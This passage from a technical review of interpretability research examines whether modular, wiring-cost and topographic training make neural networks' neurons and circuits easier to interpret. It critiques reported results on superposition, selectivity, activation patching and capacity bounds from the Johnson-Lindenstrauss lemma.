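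Single neurons also corresponded to meaningful quantities. A network trained to output $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$ had only three active neurons in its second hidden layer, one for each square. Another network computed the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, and the only active neuron in its third hidden layer closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

With so few weights left, the researchers could write out approximately what the networks computed. One network, for example, approximated $x^2$ as $-1.33x+1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU. This gives 0.98 at $x=1$ and about 0.83 at $x=-1$, where the exact value is 1 in both cases, so the match is rough in places.

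### Nine neurons for the permutations of four objects

In one of the arithmetic tasks, the network received two permutations, or reorderings, of four objects and had to name the permutation that results from combining them. The 24 permutations of four objects form the group $S_4$. Each can also be written as a 3-by-3 matrix describing a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron, and combining two permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier argued that networks learn group operations through matrices of this kind.

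The network converted each permutation into a list of trainable numbers, and after training only nine of the neurons holding these numbers were active. Liu and colleagues say this agrees exactly with the theory, since a 3-by-3 matrix has nine entries. One of the nine neurons held the permutation's sign, which is +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps to produce and −1 if it takes an odd number. The others took values close to +1, −1 or 0, and were non-zero only for certain related sets of permutations.

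There are as many learned values as matrix entries, but the values are not a linear transformation of the entries. In an appendix, the researchers looked for a linear map from the matrix entries to the nine learned values, allowing any choice of axes for the tetrahedron. The best map left 56% of the values' total squared size unexplained, and 100 different starting points gave the same result. The sign neuron alone rules out a perfect fit, because a permutation's sign is the determinant of its matrix, and representation theory implies that no weighted sum of the nine entries can reproduce it.

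Liu and colleagues suggest that the network combined several representations into a sparser one. The learned values are indeed more concentrated than those of the three tetrahedron representations they compared. Their effective size is about 80, while the three representations range from 108 to 153. The network's structure therefore reflects the mathematics of the group, but nine active neurons are not by themselves evidence that it found the textbook solution.

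### Three modules that need each other

Liu and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition, this time with remainders after division by 59. The trained network looked like a tree with three roots, so it contained three parallel modules. In two of them, the numbers formed a circle, as in the cosine-and-sine method that Nanda and colleagues had found in ordinary networks. In the third, they formed a bow tie in three dimensions.

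The intact network answered every question correctly. With one module switched off, accuracy fell to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Guessing would score under 2%. All three modules therefore contribute to the same function, and none performs a separate one.

Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote that corrects errors. In runs from other random starting points, the number of modules was usually odd, which they take as support. But if each module could find the answer alone, a vote among three should survive the loss of one, because the remaining two would still agree. The large drops suggest that the network instead adds up partial evidence from each module.

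The modules might need to be combined because, with 59 numbers spread around a circle, neighbours are only about 6 degrees apart. If the score for each answer is the cosine of its angle from the correct one, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, a difference that small errors can easily reverse. A module that arranges the numbers in a different order puts different answers next to the correct one, so the correct answer scores clearly higher than the rest only when the modules' scores are added together.

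The wiring also varied between runs. When random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth was added to the initial weights, the modules stayed mostly in the same places, but the connections to the output were quite different. All the variants had similar tree structures, so someone interpreting the networks would recognise the type of solution but would have to work out its details again for each one.

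### Little pressure towards superposition

These tasks seem to lack the conditions that produced superposition in the toy models, which were rare features and too few neurons. The two circles and the bow tie in modular addition take up seven dimensions in total, and the network had 32 for each number. The formula tasks need only a few intermediate quantities, which are almost never zero because the inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1.

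Clean neurons in these networks therefore do not show that the method can prevent superposition, but they do suggest that it can remove another source of polysemantic neurons. Researchers studying ordinary networks trained on modular addition had to rotate the activations before the circles appeared. Here the circles lined up with individual neurons without a rotation, probably because the L1 penalty also applied to the numbers that represent each input, and spreading a direction over many neurons makes that penalty larger.

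The alignment was not universal, even in a small problem. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to infer a hidden multiplier from one example and apply it to a new number. They removed the layers that normalise activations, since these work against sparsity, and penalised every weight matrix. Several neurons in the last block were correlated with the multiplier, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded it jointly and nonlinearly, even though the network had plenty of spare room.

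The most demanding test was classifying handwritten digits. The researchers arranged the neurons of each layer in a grid, to match the image, and measured distances in three dimensions. The network learned to ignore pixels near the edge, which are always blank, and the swaps moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other. In the first layer, 38 neurons had large weights, and their patterns were more complex than edge detectors. The researchers did not report separate modules for different digits or count how many features each neuron carried.

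### Circuits in a digit classifier

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether the method makes circuits easier to find. He trained a digit classifier in each of the five ways Liu and colleagues had compared, then searched each network for a circuit that detects closed circles and another that detects straight lines.

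Nainani searched for the circuits using activation patching. For circles, this meant running the network on a 3 and then on an 8, which has a similar shape but closed loops, then copying one neuron's activation from the second run into the first and measuring how much closer the outputs came to those for the 8. The circuit consisted of the neurons in each layer that brought the outputs closest. Nainani also used pairs of 5 and 6 for circles, and pairs such as 9 and 4 for lines.

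The table gives the average difference between the circuit's outputs (logits) and the full network's, where lower is better, and the share of connections left out of the circuit.

| Training | Circles: output difference | Circles: left out | Lines: output difference | Lines: left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% |
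| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 96.3% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 95.8% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 98.2% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.1% |
| All three | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% |

Most of the improvement came from L1 alone. The full method did better than L1 by 1.07 on circles but about the same on lines, where the difference of 0.05 is far smaller than the uncertainty. The ranges in the table come from resampling the test images and leave out variation between training runs, because Nainani trained one network of each kind. Comparing L1 with and without swaps gives a rough idea of that variation. If swaps cannot affect learning under a plain L1 penalty, those two networks should differ only by chance, and their output differences are 0.39 apart on circles and 0.31 apart on lines. The full method's advantage on circles is well above that level.

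The output differences are also hard to compare between networks. A penalty on weights tends to shrink a network's outputs, and smaller outputs produce smaller differences even if the circuit is no more faithful. Accuracy avoids this problem. The circle circuit from the full method classified 97.0% of the images of 3s and 8s correctly, compared with 96.1% for the circuit from L1 alone.

The full method produced sparser circuits, but probably because the whole network was sparser. In the network with no penalty, both circuits left out 86.4% of connections, as one would expect if the search kept a fixed number of neurons per layer. If it kept the same number in the other networks, the rest of their sparsity came from weights that training had already reduced to almost zero. On circles, about a third of the possible connections between the chosen neurons survived in the L1 network and about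 a tenth with the full method.

The L1 network may also have had a weaker penalty. If its settings differed only in having $A=0$, then every connection had length 0.5, the value of $y_*$ in the digit experiments of Liu and colleagues. With $A=2$, the average length would be more than twice that, so the penalty on the distance-dependent networks would be stronger at the same $\lambda$. Matching the total penalty strength would show how much the layout contributes. Search time improved only slightly, by about 2%, and the swaps added memory use and running time during training.

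### Where a wiring cost allows mixing

Nainani also warns that modular training may leave so few active neurons that all of them become polysemantic. In that case, finding a small circuit would not make it readable. He left the effect of modularity on superposition to future work, but a small calculation shows which kinds of mixing a penalty on long connections would discourage.

The neuron from the opening section stores two features, one with weight +1 and one with weight −1, using two incoming and two outgoing weights of size 1. Giving each feature its own neuron also takes four weights of size 1, so a plain L1 penalty is the same either way. For the wiring cost, suppose that $A=2$, $y_*=0.1$, and each feature's output lies directly above its input.

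| Position of the two features | Cost with separate neurons | Cost with a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends of the layer | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Next to each other, in a layer of 50 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

Sharing a neuron between distant features incurs eleven times the penalty of giving them separate neurons, while sharing one between neighbouring features incurs only 20% more. If features outnumber neurons, the penalty is therefore lowest when the extra features go on neurons that already hold nearby ones. So penalising long connections should separate the features of different modules but still permit superposition within a module. Nobody has tested this by counting the features in a network trained with such a penalty.

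### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

Specialised modules have a better chance of forming on larger tasks. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network on 20 simple tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share a common set of steps, so an efficient network could build one group of neurons for each step and reuse it across tasks. The 400 hidden neurons sat on a 20-by-20 grid. The loss included an L1 penalty on all weights and an additional distance-dependent L1 penalty on the weights between hidden neurons. Training again used swaps.

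After training, only about 100 neurons in the middle of the grid did much. The researchers sorted them into clusters by how strongly each neuron's activity varied within each of the 20 tasks. Earlier work had shown that ordinary recurrent networks form such clusters, so the researchers wanted to know whether members of the same cluster would lie close together.

To test whether clusters of neurons sat together on the grid, the researchers counted isolated neurons, those with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours, and measured how far the clusters spread. They then shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times for comparison. The network with the wiring cost had fewer isolated neurons and more compact clusters than almost any shuffled version, while networks with L1 alone or no penalty looked like random arrangements. The result held when the neurons lay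 along a line, and for 84 harder tasks. The researchers needed the harder tasks because a network can solve the original 20 even if each hidden neuron connects back only to itself.

This is good evidence that penalising long connections turns groups of similar neurons into groups that an observer can locate. However, the clusters reflect similar activity, and the researchers did not switch them off to see which tasks would fail. Connection strength fell with distance but rose again at about 0.6 of the grid's width, which the researchers attribute to links between modules.

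Activity across tasks also cannot show whether a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that responds during ten tasks might perform one step that all ten share or do several unrelated things, and its activity would vary across tasks in the same way in both cases.

### Modules and mixed neurons

Neuroscientists have studied a related design, the spatially embedded recurrent network, which Achterberg and colleagues introduced in 2023. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) trained over a thousand such networks to find out what kind of modularity they develop. Each had 100 neurons at fixed positions in a three-dimensional box. The penalty on each connection was the size of its weight multiplied by its length and by the "communicability" of its two neurons, which adds up all the routes between them but counts longer routes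 less. A connection was therefore penalised more if it was long or if many other routes already linked its two neurons.

One set of networks had to remember a goal position on a small grid and later choose the nearer of two options. A separate set, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, learned to recognise spoken digits. In both sets, the spatial networks had a higher $Q$ than networks with a plain L1 penalty.

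Spatial and L1 networks also differed in how they distributed weight across connections. Sheeran and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights, which is high when many connections share the total weight evenly and low when a few carry most of it. Among the spatial networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy. L1 networks could also be modular, but their entropy stayed high. Networks with a penalty on distance alone had the lowest entropy, which suggests that distance is the main cause of low entropy.

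The researchers present low entropy as a sign that one can read the structure from the constraints, because strong weights tend to lie on short connections. This tendency was modest in the networks they plotted. The correlation between weight and length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, when length accounted for about 8% of the variation in weight.

A structure that follows from the layout may not match the task. Clune and colleagues met the same problem when their penalty produced modules for a task with no parts. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks with a distance penalty kept becoming more modular as the penalty grew stronger, while the modularity of the other networks seemed to peak at a weaker penalty. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes recurrent networks laid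 out like a real brain. The geometry shaped these networks early in training, and learning the task partly reversed its effect.

Modules and neurons with mixed selectivity may also exist together in spatial networks. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of task variables, such as the goal and the available options. Sheeran and colleagues list both modular connections and mixed selectivity among earlier findings on spatial networks. If both occur in the same networks, the weights divide into modules while individual neurons remain hard to interpret.

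The evidence for this is thin, though. Sheeran and colleagues mention it as background, and they measured only the weights and dynamics of their own networks, not what each neuron responds to. Mixed selectivity is also a weaker condition than superposition. The choice task has few variables, so 100 neurons are more than enough for each variable to have its own. Mixing in such a network could come from a rotation of the feature directions, which involves no superposition.

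### Learning the positions

All these methods train the weights directly and use distance only to penalise them. Erb, Boccato and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions*, instead set the weight between two neurons to 1 divided by the distance between them, and trained the neurons' positions. Another trainable number for each neuron determines whether its output counts as positive or negative.

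Calculating each weight from the distance between the two neurons it connects reduces a digit classifier with 2,048 hidden neurons from 1.6 million trainable parameters to about 10,600, with some loss of accuracy. Every neuron still connects to every neuron in the next layer, because a finite distance always gives a non-zero weight. Dividing the network into separate groups therefore requires pruning the longest connections afterwards.

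The design forces neighbouring neurons to respond to nearly the same inputs. In the version where layers are a distance of 1 apart, two neurons in the same layer that lie 0.01 apart have incoming weights that differ by at most 0.01. Penalising long connections in a network with ordinary weights doesn't guarantee this similarity, because two neighbours can respond to quite different inputs as long as the neurons they connect to are also close by.

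## Making neighbouring neurons similar

In the networks of Erb and colleagues, neighbouring neurons were similar as a side effect of how distance set the weights. Topographic training encourages this similarity directly, by arranging a layer's neurons on a two-dimensional grid, usually called a sheet, and adding a penalty to the loss when neighbours differ. The idea comes from the brain, where nearby cells often respond to similar things. If neurons that do similar work are side by side, an interpreter could look for a function in one patch of the sheet instead of searching the whole layer.

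### A penalty on differences

The simplest version penalises the squared difference between neighbours' weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\alpha\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}}\|w_i-w_j\|^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s incoming weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent on the second term moves each neuron's weights towards the average of its neighbours' weights.

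Researchers often present this kind of smoothness as a stand-in for short wiring. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) call their penalty a proxy for the length of neural wiring, and *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) gives the same justification. But a topographic penalty and a wiring penalty can rank two networks in opposite order. Suppose two neighbouring neurons both receive a weight of 1 from the same input at the far end of the previous layer. With the settings Liu and colleagues used for formulas, the wiring penalty is about 2.1 per connection, while the topographic penalty is zero because the neurons have identical weights. Now suppose each neuron receives a weight of 1 from its own input directly below. The wiring penalty is only 0.1 per connection, but the topographic penalty is $2\alpha$, because the neurons'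 weights differ by 1 on each of two inputs.

The topographic penalty also works against neurons that hold one feature each. Suppose an input carries a single feature and its squared weights to the sheet add up to 1. If all the weight goes to one neuron, that neuron differs by 1 from each of the four neurons beside it, so the penalty is $4\alpha$. If the weight spreads evenly over a patch of $n$ by $n$ neurons, each neuron gets $1/n$ and the patch has $4n$ neighbouring pairs along its border, so the penalty is $4\alpha/n$. The penalty for a 4-by-4 patch is a quarter of the penalty for a single neuron. But a sheet of 384 neurons has room for only 24 separate patches of that size. A network with more features must use smaller patches or let them overlap, and overlap makes neurons polysemantic.

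Squaring the differences also favours gradual changes across the sheet over clear borders between modules. If a weight has to rise from 0 to 1 along a row of neurons, one sudden jump adds $\alpha$ to the penalty, while five steps of 0.2 add $\alpha/5$ in total.

### TopoNets

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, trained standard image classifiers and small language models with a topographic loss that they named TopoLoss. It compares the sheet with a blurred copy of itself:

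$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{training}}-\frac{\tau}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\cdot C_i'}{\|C_i\|\,\|C_i'\|}$$

$C_i$ is the map of weights from input $i$ to every neuron on the sheet. $C_i'$ is the same map after shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it back to full size, which removes fine detail. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which equals 1 if they have the same pattern, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking all the weights lowers the squared-difference penalty but leaves this one unchanged. Both penalties favour spreading a feature over neighbouring neurons. If the blurring replaces each 3-by-3 patch with its average, a feature on a single neuron has a similarity of 1/3, and a feature spread evenly over the patch has a similarity of 1.

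This sharing has a drawback, which *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) had already described for an earlier loss on neighbours' weights. A difficult task needs varied features, but the loss pushes neighbours to detect the same ones.

The neurons seem to have become partly redundant. In a language model, Deb and colleagues applied the loss to the first layer of each feed-forward block, then shrank the trained sheets the way one shrinks an image. Removing 80% of those layers' weights cut the whole model from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters, and the models with strong topography kept most of their performance. One would expect this if each patch holds several near-copies, since their average can replace them all.

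Deb and colleagues also found patches of neurons in an image classifier that preferred faces, bodies or scenes. The face and body patches largely overlapped, while the face and scene patches lay apart, as they do in the brain. But neighbours with almost equal incoming weights respond alike to any set of images, so any preference shows up as a patch. The maps show where the neurons that prefer faces are, but not what else those neurons respond to. Deb and colleagues conclude that topography improves interpretability, but they measured performance, efficiency, dimension and resemblance to the brain.

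### Similar weights, similar responses

One could also penalise differences between neighbours' activations instead of their weights. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, compared a loss that penalised the distance between neighbours' incoming weights with one that penalised low correlation between their activations. For each loss, they trained ten small image classifiers with a sheet of 121 neurons at each of six strengths.

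At its highest strength, the activation loss made about 21% of all pairs of neurons almost perfectly correlated, but it did not produce a smooth map. On handwritten digits, similar neurons were mostly no closer together than in ordinary networks. Truong and Hasson explain that a neuron could satisfy the loss by becoming similar to just one neighbour. The weight loss did bring similar neurons together, but it also produced near-copies, with 12% of pairs almost perfectly correlated on digits and 19% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

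The copies made these networks less sensitive to noise. When Truong and Hasson added random numbers to the output weights, networks trained with the weight loss lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. But their neurons were active on more images. A neuron that responds to more images isn't necessarily polysemantic, but if each neuron were specialising in a narrow feature, one would expect it to respond to fewer.

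Results in language models are similar but coarser. Rathi and colleagues trained a model with a loss that rewards correlations between units' activations that match the inverse distances between the units. They then compared the model's responses to 160 sentences and 160 strings of nonsense words, and found patches of units that responded more strongly to sentences. Other patches responded more strongly to nouns or to verbs. The noun and verb clustering was moderate for individual units and became strong only after the researchers averaged each unit with its neighbours to imitate a brain scanner, which makes any map smoother. A stronger response to sentences is also far too broad to count as a feature, since a unit could show it while responding to many unrelated things in the text. *Topoformer* (2025), which describes another topographic language model, calls interpretability "far from solved"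 because the main patterns across the model's sheets of units had no obvious meaning.

### Testing for selective neurons and causal clusters

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether topographic training makes single neurons more selective, whether it reduces superposition as measured by a sparse autoencoder, and whether it concentrates a class's causal effect in a small group of neurons.

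They credit their loss to *TopoNets*, naming the wrong authors, and give it the same name, but their formula is the squared difference given above. The mix-up may come from the released code, since PyPI's *TopoLoss* page shows a loss called LaplacianPyramid, and Ranka and colleagues describe theirs as a Laplacian penalty.

The researchers trained ViT-S, a small transformer that cuts an image into squares and treats each as a token. They used ImageNet-100 and set $\alpha$ to 0, 0.1 or 1, with three random seeds for each strength. They applied the penalty to the weights that produce the output of attention, the part of each block that moves information between tokens. This output has 384 numbers, which they arranged on a 16-by-24 sheet. They took their main measurements in a middle layer.

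| Measure | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Selectivity of single units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Active autoencoder features per token | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
| Effect of patching the 16 most active units, relative to 16 random ones | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Mean distance between those 16 units on the sheet | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
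| Directions needed for 95% of the variance | 167 | 158 | 142 |

### Selectivity did not change

The selectivity score measures how unevenly a unit's activation is distributed over the 100 classes. If $H$ is the entropy of that distribution and $H_{\max}$ the entropy of a uniform one, the score is $(H_{\max}-H)/H_{\max}$. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit that responds equally to $n$ classes and not at all to the others scores $1-\ln n/\ln 100$, so the average score of 0.234 matches a unit that responds equally to about 34 classes.

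The rise to 0.236 is no larger than the variation between seeds. The share of units scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but in a layer of 384 units that is a change from one unit to three.

Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that classes may be too coarse for this purpose. A unit that detects stripes would respond to every striped animal and score low despite representing one feature, while a polysemantic unit that responds to one breed of dog and one type of boat would score 0.85. The definition also doesn't specify how to treat negative activations, which attention outputs can have. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the number of features per unit stayed the same.

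Still, there was little reason to expect an improvement. The 384 numbers are added to the shared vector without passing through an activation function, so their axes have no special meaning, and the penalty favours spreading each feature over a patch. A fairer test would use the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, where Deb and colleagues applied their loss.

### An autoencoder that was not sparse

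The number of active autoencoder features also fell by 11%. Over the same range, the share of features that almost never activate rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. Ranka and colleagues treat both changes as suggestive evidence of less superposition.

According to the main text, the autoencoder had 2,048 features and kept only the 32 strongest for each token, but the reported counts of active features are more than thirty times that limit. An appendix describes an autoencoder with 1,536 features and an L1 penalty instead of the limit. Its counts are similar, at 1,304 without the topographic penalty and 1,189 with $\alpha=1$. If the main results came from the same design, they show the share of features active on a typical token falling from 83% to 74%.

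This autoencoder did not find a sparse explanation of the activations, because most of its features were active. The activations have only 384 numbers, so 384 independent directions could rebuild them exactly, yet the autoencoder used more than a thousand. A useful autoencoder's features should be more selective for class than the raw units, but these were much less selective. They scored 0.021 to 0.026, about what a feature would get for responding equally to 90 of the 100 classes.

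The penalised networks may also have fewer active features simply because they learned less. Across the nine networks, accuracy accounts for 72% of the variation in the number of active features. This doesn't show that lower accuracy caused the lower counts, because the three networks with the strongest penalty had both, and the penalty could have caused each separately. Ranka and colleagues argue against the accuracy explanation by pointing to the networks with $\alpha=0.1$, in which the number of active features rose while the dimension of the activations fell. But accuracy also rose slightly in those networks, so the accuracy explanation predicts more active features there too.

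Even with a sound autoencoder, feature counts are difficult to compare between networks. Gohil, Sheng and Feng point out in *ViSAEBench* that vision research has no standard way to compare sparse autoencoders, and their results suggest that much of the variation in autoencoder quality comes from the underlying network. A lower count may mean that a network has fewer features, or that the autoencoder describes it less well.

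### Patching sixteen units

The third result is the strongest. For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied those units' activations from an image of the class into an image of another class and measured the absolute change in the network's outputs. They divided this by the change from doing the same with 16 random units. The ratio rose from 1.68 in ordinary networks to 2.79 with $\alpha=1$.

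They call these groups "topographic clusters", but they chose the units by activation, not by position. Two random units on the sheet are 10.6 steps apart on average. The 16 chosen units were also 10.6 steps apart on average in the ordinary networks, and 9.9 with the strongest penalty. They would average 2.1 steps apart in a 4-by-4 patch, so the penalty moved them about 8% of the way from a random scatter to a patch. The units could still form smaller groups, since eight pairs of neighbours scattered at random would give almost exactly the measured distance. Either way, an interpreter could not find these units by looking at one region of the sheet. Patching contiguous blocks of units would have tested whether location matters.

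The rise in the ratio might also come from redundancy. Suppose patching any one unit changes an output by the same small amount. If 16 units push the output in random directions, their effects mostly cancel and typically total about four times that amount, compared with sixteen times if they all push in the same direction. Units with similar incoming weights will tend to become active together, so more of them may push the same way. The group would then have a larger effect even if no unit had become more important or more specialised.

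Calling the units "causally sufficient" for a class is also too strong. Sufficiency would require the patched network to predict that class, but the measure counts any change in the outputs, including one away from the class. The tables report the effects of the chosen units and of random units separately only at $\alpha=1$, so they don't show how much of the higher ratio came from random units having less effect.

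The strength of the statistical evidence depends on whether classes or networks count as trials. Ranka and colleagues report $p<0.0001$ from 60 measurements, but these are 20 classes in each of three networks, and classes tested in the same network are not independent. Comparing the networks gives $p=0.082$. The effect may well be real, since all three networks with $\alpha=1$ had average ratios above 2.5, but three networks are too few to estimate its size with confidence.

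The effect did not appear in a smaller transformer with four layers, where the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.12 at $\alpha=1$. That network had only one seed per strength and differed in width and training as well as depth. The strongest penalty also made its penalised weights 3.4 times as large. This is possible because the penalty applies only to differences between neighbours, so they can share large weights without being penalised. The researchers tried a strength of 0.38 to correct for this growth, but the ratio was 1.11.

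### Fewer independent directions

The most consistent effect of topographic training is that a layer's activations vary in fewer directions. Ranka and colleagues found that the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 167 to 142, or about 15%. Neurons that are near-copies of each other would have this effect. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, their shared direction accounts for 95% of their variance, so the pair counts as one direction.

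Deb and colleagues used a different measure, the effective dimension. This is the square of the sum of the variances along the main directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It gives 1.1 for the same pair of neurons. In both their image and language models, the effective dimension fell as the sheet became smoother. It had no significant relationship with performance, so the loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the drop in dimension. Truong and Hasson found the same decline as their penalty grew, although with the weakest penalty the dimension was higher than in ordinary networks.

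Using fewer directions could increase superposition, because a layer must then either drop some features or let their directions overlap more. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which of these happened depended on how rare and how important the features were. Dividing Ranka and colleagues' count of active features by their number of directions gives 7.6 for the ordinary networks, 8.3 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 8.0 at $\alpha=1$. The feature counts are too doubtful to show that superposition increased, but they don't support the claim that it decreased.

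A direction with little variance can still carry a feature, especially a rare one. Two nearly identical neurons might encode a common feature in their sum and a rare one in their small difference, and a count of the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance would miss the rare one. The penalty discourages this arrangement but doesn't rule it out. A toy model with known features and the same penalty would show whether the rare features disappear or survive in those small differences.

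## Does dividing a layer into blocks leave less room for superposition?

Topographic training seems to leave a layer's activations with somewhat fewer directions to vary in. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an earlier version of their paper on the clusterability penalty, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) claim that dividing a layer into blocks has a far stronger effect. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a layer of $n$ neurons grows exponentially with $n$. They argue that if the weights into the layer form separate blocks of $n_1,\dots,n_k$ neurons, this number falls from $e^{n_1+\dots+n_k}$ to $e^{n_1}+\dots+e^{n_k}$. The network would then have far fewer possible features, and a sparse autoencoder would have an exponentially smaller space to search.

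A layer does have room for exponentially many features, although the formula for how many is unreliable. Dividing the layer into blocks does not imply the claimed reduction in that number, and even the reduced number is too large to limit superposition.

### How many directions fit

The formula comes from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984 about squeezing points into fewer dimensions. It takes any set of $m$ points and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If

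$$n>\frac{8\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then some linear map sends the points into $n$ dimensions and changes every squared distance between them by a factor of at most $1\pm\varepsilon$. Applied to $m$ vectors at right angles, this gives $m$ vectors in $n$ dimensions that are still roughly at right angles, for any $m$ below $e^{\varepsilon^2n/8}$. (The sum over blocks leaves out the factor $\varepsilon^2/8$, which is 1/32 at $\varepsilon=0.5$.)

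The lemma guarantees that at least this many directions fit, but the guarantee can be very weak. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 768 dimensions, the formula gives $e^{0.96}$, or between two and three directions, although the 768 axes are exactly orthogonal and so all fit.

Upper limits have to come from other arguments. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compares areas on a sphere to show that 768 dimensions hold at most about $10^{100}$ directions whose pairwise cosines stay within 0.1 of zero. The survey calls such estimates "quite useless", because for exactly orthogonal vectors they give a number far above the true maximum, which is the dimension. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proves that the lemma's dimension can't be reduced by more than a constant factor if the lemma has to work for every set of points. That result concerns the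 hardest sets, so it doesn't make the lemma's guarantee an upper limit on the number of nearly orthogonal directions.

The formula can give far fewer directions than actually fit. For 3,072 neurons, the width of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lemma guarantees $e^{96}$ directions, or about $5\times10^{41}$. But two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a cosine beyond ±0.5 with probability at most $2e^{-n/8}$, so one can draw about $e^{192}$ of them, or $10^{83}$, the square of the lemma's number, before expecting a single pair that close.

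The lemma also doesn't guarantee that vectors stay nearly orthogonal at this tolerance. It allows squared lengths and squared distances to change by up to half, so two perpendicular unit vectors can end up pointing in opposite directions or with a cosine of 2/3.

The number of directions that fit in a layer also doesn't determine how many features the layer can use. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that papers call capacity, and the number of directions that fit is separate from the number of features a decoder can read back. In one of their examples, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. A ReLU readout exactly recovers a feature that is active alone. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

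### What a perfectly modular matrix lets through

Suppose the weight matrix between two layers is the identity, so each neuron connects only to its counterpart, with weight 1. The clusterability $C$ is 1 for any division into matching groups, which makes the matrix as modular as possible. The matrix also copies every activation, and a second ReLU does not change the copies because activations from a ReLU layer are never negative. Any set of directions in the first layer therefore reaches the second unchanged, so block weights do not by themselves reduce the number of directions a layer can hold.

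The sum over blocks counts only directions that lie entirely inside one block. A direction can instead have a component in every block, and block weights pass these components forward in parallel, as they do for $x$ and $y$ in the first four-neuron network of the opening section.

Each feature would stay inside one block if every matrix from the input onwards had the same blocks and each input feature entered only one of them. The experiments with the clusterability penalty did not meet this condition. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, the penalty applied to only one matrix, so all the earlier layers could mix features across its groups. In the language models, the penalty divided the shared vector arbitrarily, so each group of neurons received a fragment of nearly every feature.

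Golechha and colleagues make a similar claim about linear regions. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on, so its on/off patterns divide the input space into regions. Two layers of $n$ neurons have at most $2^n\times2^n$ joint patterns. They say that dividing the second layer into $k$ blocks of $n_1,\dots,n_k$ neurons replaces its factor of $2^n$ with the sum $2^{n_1}+\dots+2^{n_k}$, which would make the network's function much simpler.

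The identity matrix is a counterexample here too. If each neuron has a bias of −1, it switches on when its input exceeds 1. The inputs can vary independently, so the layer's $n$ neurons can reach all $2^n$ on/off patterns. Any pattern in one block can occur with any pattern in another, so the number of patterns in the layer is the product of the numbers in each block. Two blocks of two neurons have $4\times4=16$ patterns, while adding the blocks' counts gives only $4+4=8$.

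The joint count for two layers is also wrong. Suppose eight inputs pass through an identity layer with no bias and then an identity layer with a bias of −1, divided into four blocks of two. Each input has three possible ranges (below 0, from 0 to 1, above 1), so there are $3^8=6{,}561$ joint patterns, but the formula allows only $2^8\times4\times2^2=4{,}096$. Block weights do restrict which functions a network can compute, as Golechha and colleagues say, but the restriction is not the exponential one in their formula.

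### Granting the smaller number

If each feature is confined to one block, splitting 3,072 neurons into four blocks reduces the number of directions given by the lemma from $5\times10^{41}$ to $4e^{24}$, or about $10^{11}$, for $\varepsilon=0.5$. That still leaves room for about 35 million directions per neuron.

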